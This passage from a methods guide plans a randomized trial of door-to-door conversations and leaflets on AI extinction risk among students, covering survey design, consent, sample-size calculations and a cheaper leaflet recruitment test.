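The researcher first invites students to a paid online survey about current issues. It might have 40 questions, including six or eight about AI: how likely extinction is, whether governments should pause development, and how much the subject matters to the student's vote. A computer then randomly splits the students who answer into two groups. Volunteers go to each student's door and confirm the student's name before mentioning either topic. They have a five-minute conversation about AI extinction risk with one group and a placebo conversation, such as one about recycling, with the other. To test leaflets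 instead, they would put one about AI or one about recycling in each student's mailbox.

A month later, the researcher emails everyone the volunteers reached and invites them to the next round of the survey. The email doesn't mention the visit, and the volunteers never mention the survey, which reduces the risk that people give the answers they think the researcher wants (a demand effect).

Consent is harder to arrange when part of the purpose has to stay hidden. In the first survey, the researcher can truthfully tell students that the study is about how opinions on public issues change, that there will be another survey, and that they can leave at any time. The researcher could also warn them that campaigners may visit, which is more candid but makes it easier to guess that the visit and the surveys are connected. An ethics committee should decide whether to include the warning. After the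 last survey, the researcher should explain everything and let people withdraw their answers. Broockman and colleagues also point out that trying to change people's minds for research has an ethical downside, and that an efficient trial does it to fewer people.

The first survey also lets the researcher check for uneven dropout by comparing the initial views of the people in each group who answered the later survey. The organization running the trial should write down its main outcome before anyone knocks on a door, and commit to publishing the result either way.

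### How many people it needs

The number of people who have to answer the final survey in each group is:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. For a yes-or-no question that splits people about evenly, a d of 0.1 is a difference of roughly 5 percentage points.

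The first survey reduces the number of people needed, because it removes much of the variation between people. It multiplies the formula by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between people's first and last answers. Broockman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.9 when they averaged many questions about abortion, so they needed only 19% as many people. The last column of the table assumes that a survey about AI would reach the same correlation.

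| Effect on the final survey | d | People per group without a first survey | People per group with a first survey (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.1 | About 1,570 | About 300 |
| 1.6 points (a conversation, middle case) | 0.032 | About 15,300 | About 2,900 |
| 1 point | 0.02 | About 39,200 | About 7,450 |
| 0.2 points (a leaflet, middle case) | 0.004 | About 980,000 | About 186,000 |

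It probably wouldn't do quite as well, because people's opinions on AI are less settled than their opinions on abortion. Less settled opinions may be easier to change, but they also make persuasion harder to measure. With a correlation of 0.7, the 300 in the first row becomes 800.

Even with 300 per group, the trial is a large project for a student club. If three-quarters of students answer the second survey, as in Broockman and colleagues' work, volunteers need to have 800 conversations, half of them about recycling. If they find half the students at home, 1,600 students have to complete the first survey. Paying students $5 per survey would cost $11,000 over the two rounds. A prize draw would be cheaper, though fewer people might answer.

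For that effort, the club could reliably detect an effect of 5 points or more after a month, which is about three times the middle estimate for a conversation. A null result would therefore count against the most optimistic claims, such as that one person in ten changes their mind and most of them still hold the new view a month later, but it would not show that conversations are useless.

No local group could run a trial large enough to measure the effect of a leaflet. Even recruiting a thousand people for each arm of the trial, which would be a huge undertaking for volunteers, and giving them an excellent first survey would reliably detect only effects of about 2.7 points or more, which is over 13 times the middle estimate for a leaflet. Small trials can also do harm by producing misleading results. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* warns that imprecise experiments may miss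 small effects and tend to exaggerate the ones they find. With 100 people in each arm and no first survey, a difference has to reach about 14 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1 point, every significant result is therefore at least 14 times too large, and about one in three is in the wrong direction. A group that published only its successes could sincerely report that a leaflet is very persuasive when it has almost no effect.

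PauseAI US has more than 50 local groups that could share the work. If 50 of them each held about 155 conversations, again with half as placebos, the trial could detect an effect of 1.6 points, the middle estimate. The surveys would cost about $106,000 at the same prices, so they would need a funder.

A group without one can still test which of two leaflets recruits more people, without surveying anyone. It prints a different sign-up code on each version and shuffles the copies together, so that volunteers can't choose who gets which. If one leaflet recruits one recipient in 200 and the other one in 100, detecting the difference takes about 4,700 copies of each. Handing out both sets at 100 leaflets an hour takes 94 volunteer hours, which ten volunteers could do in a couple of weekends.
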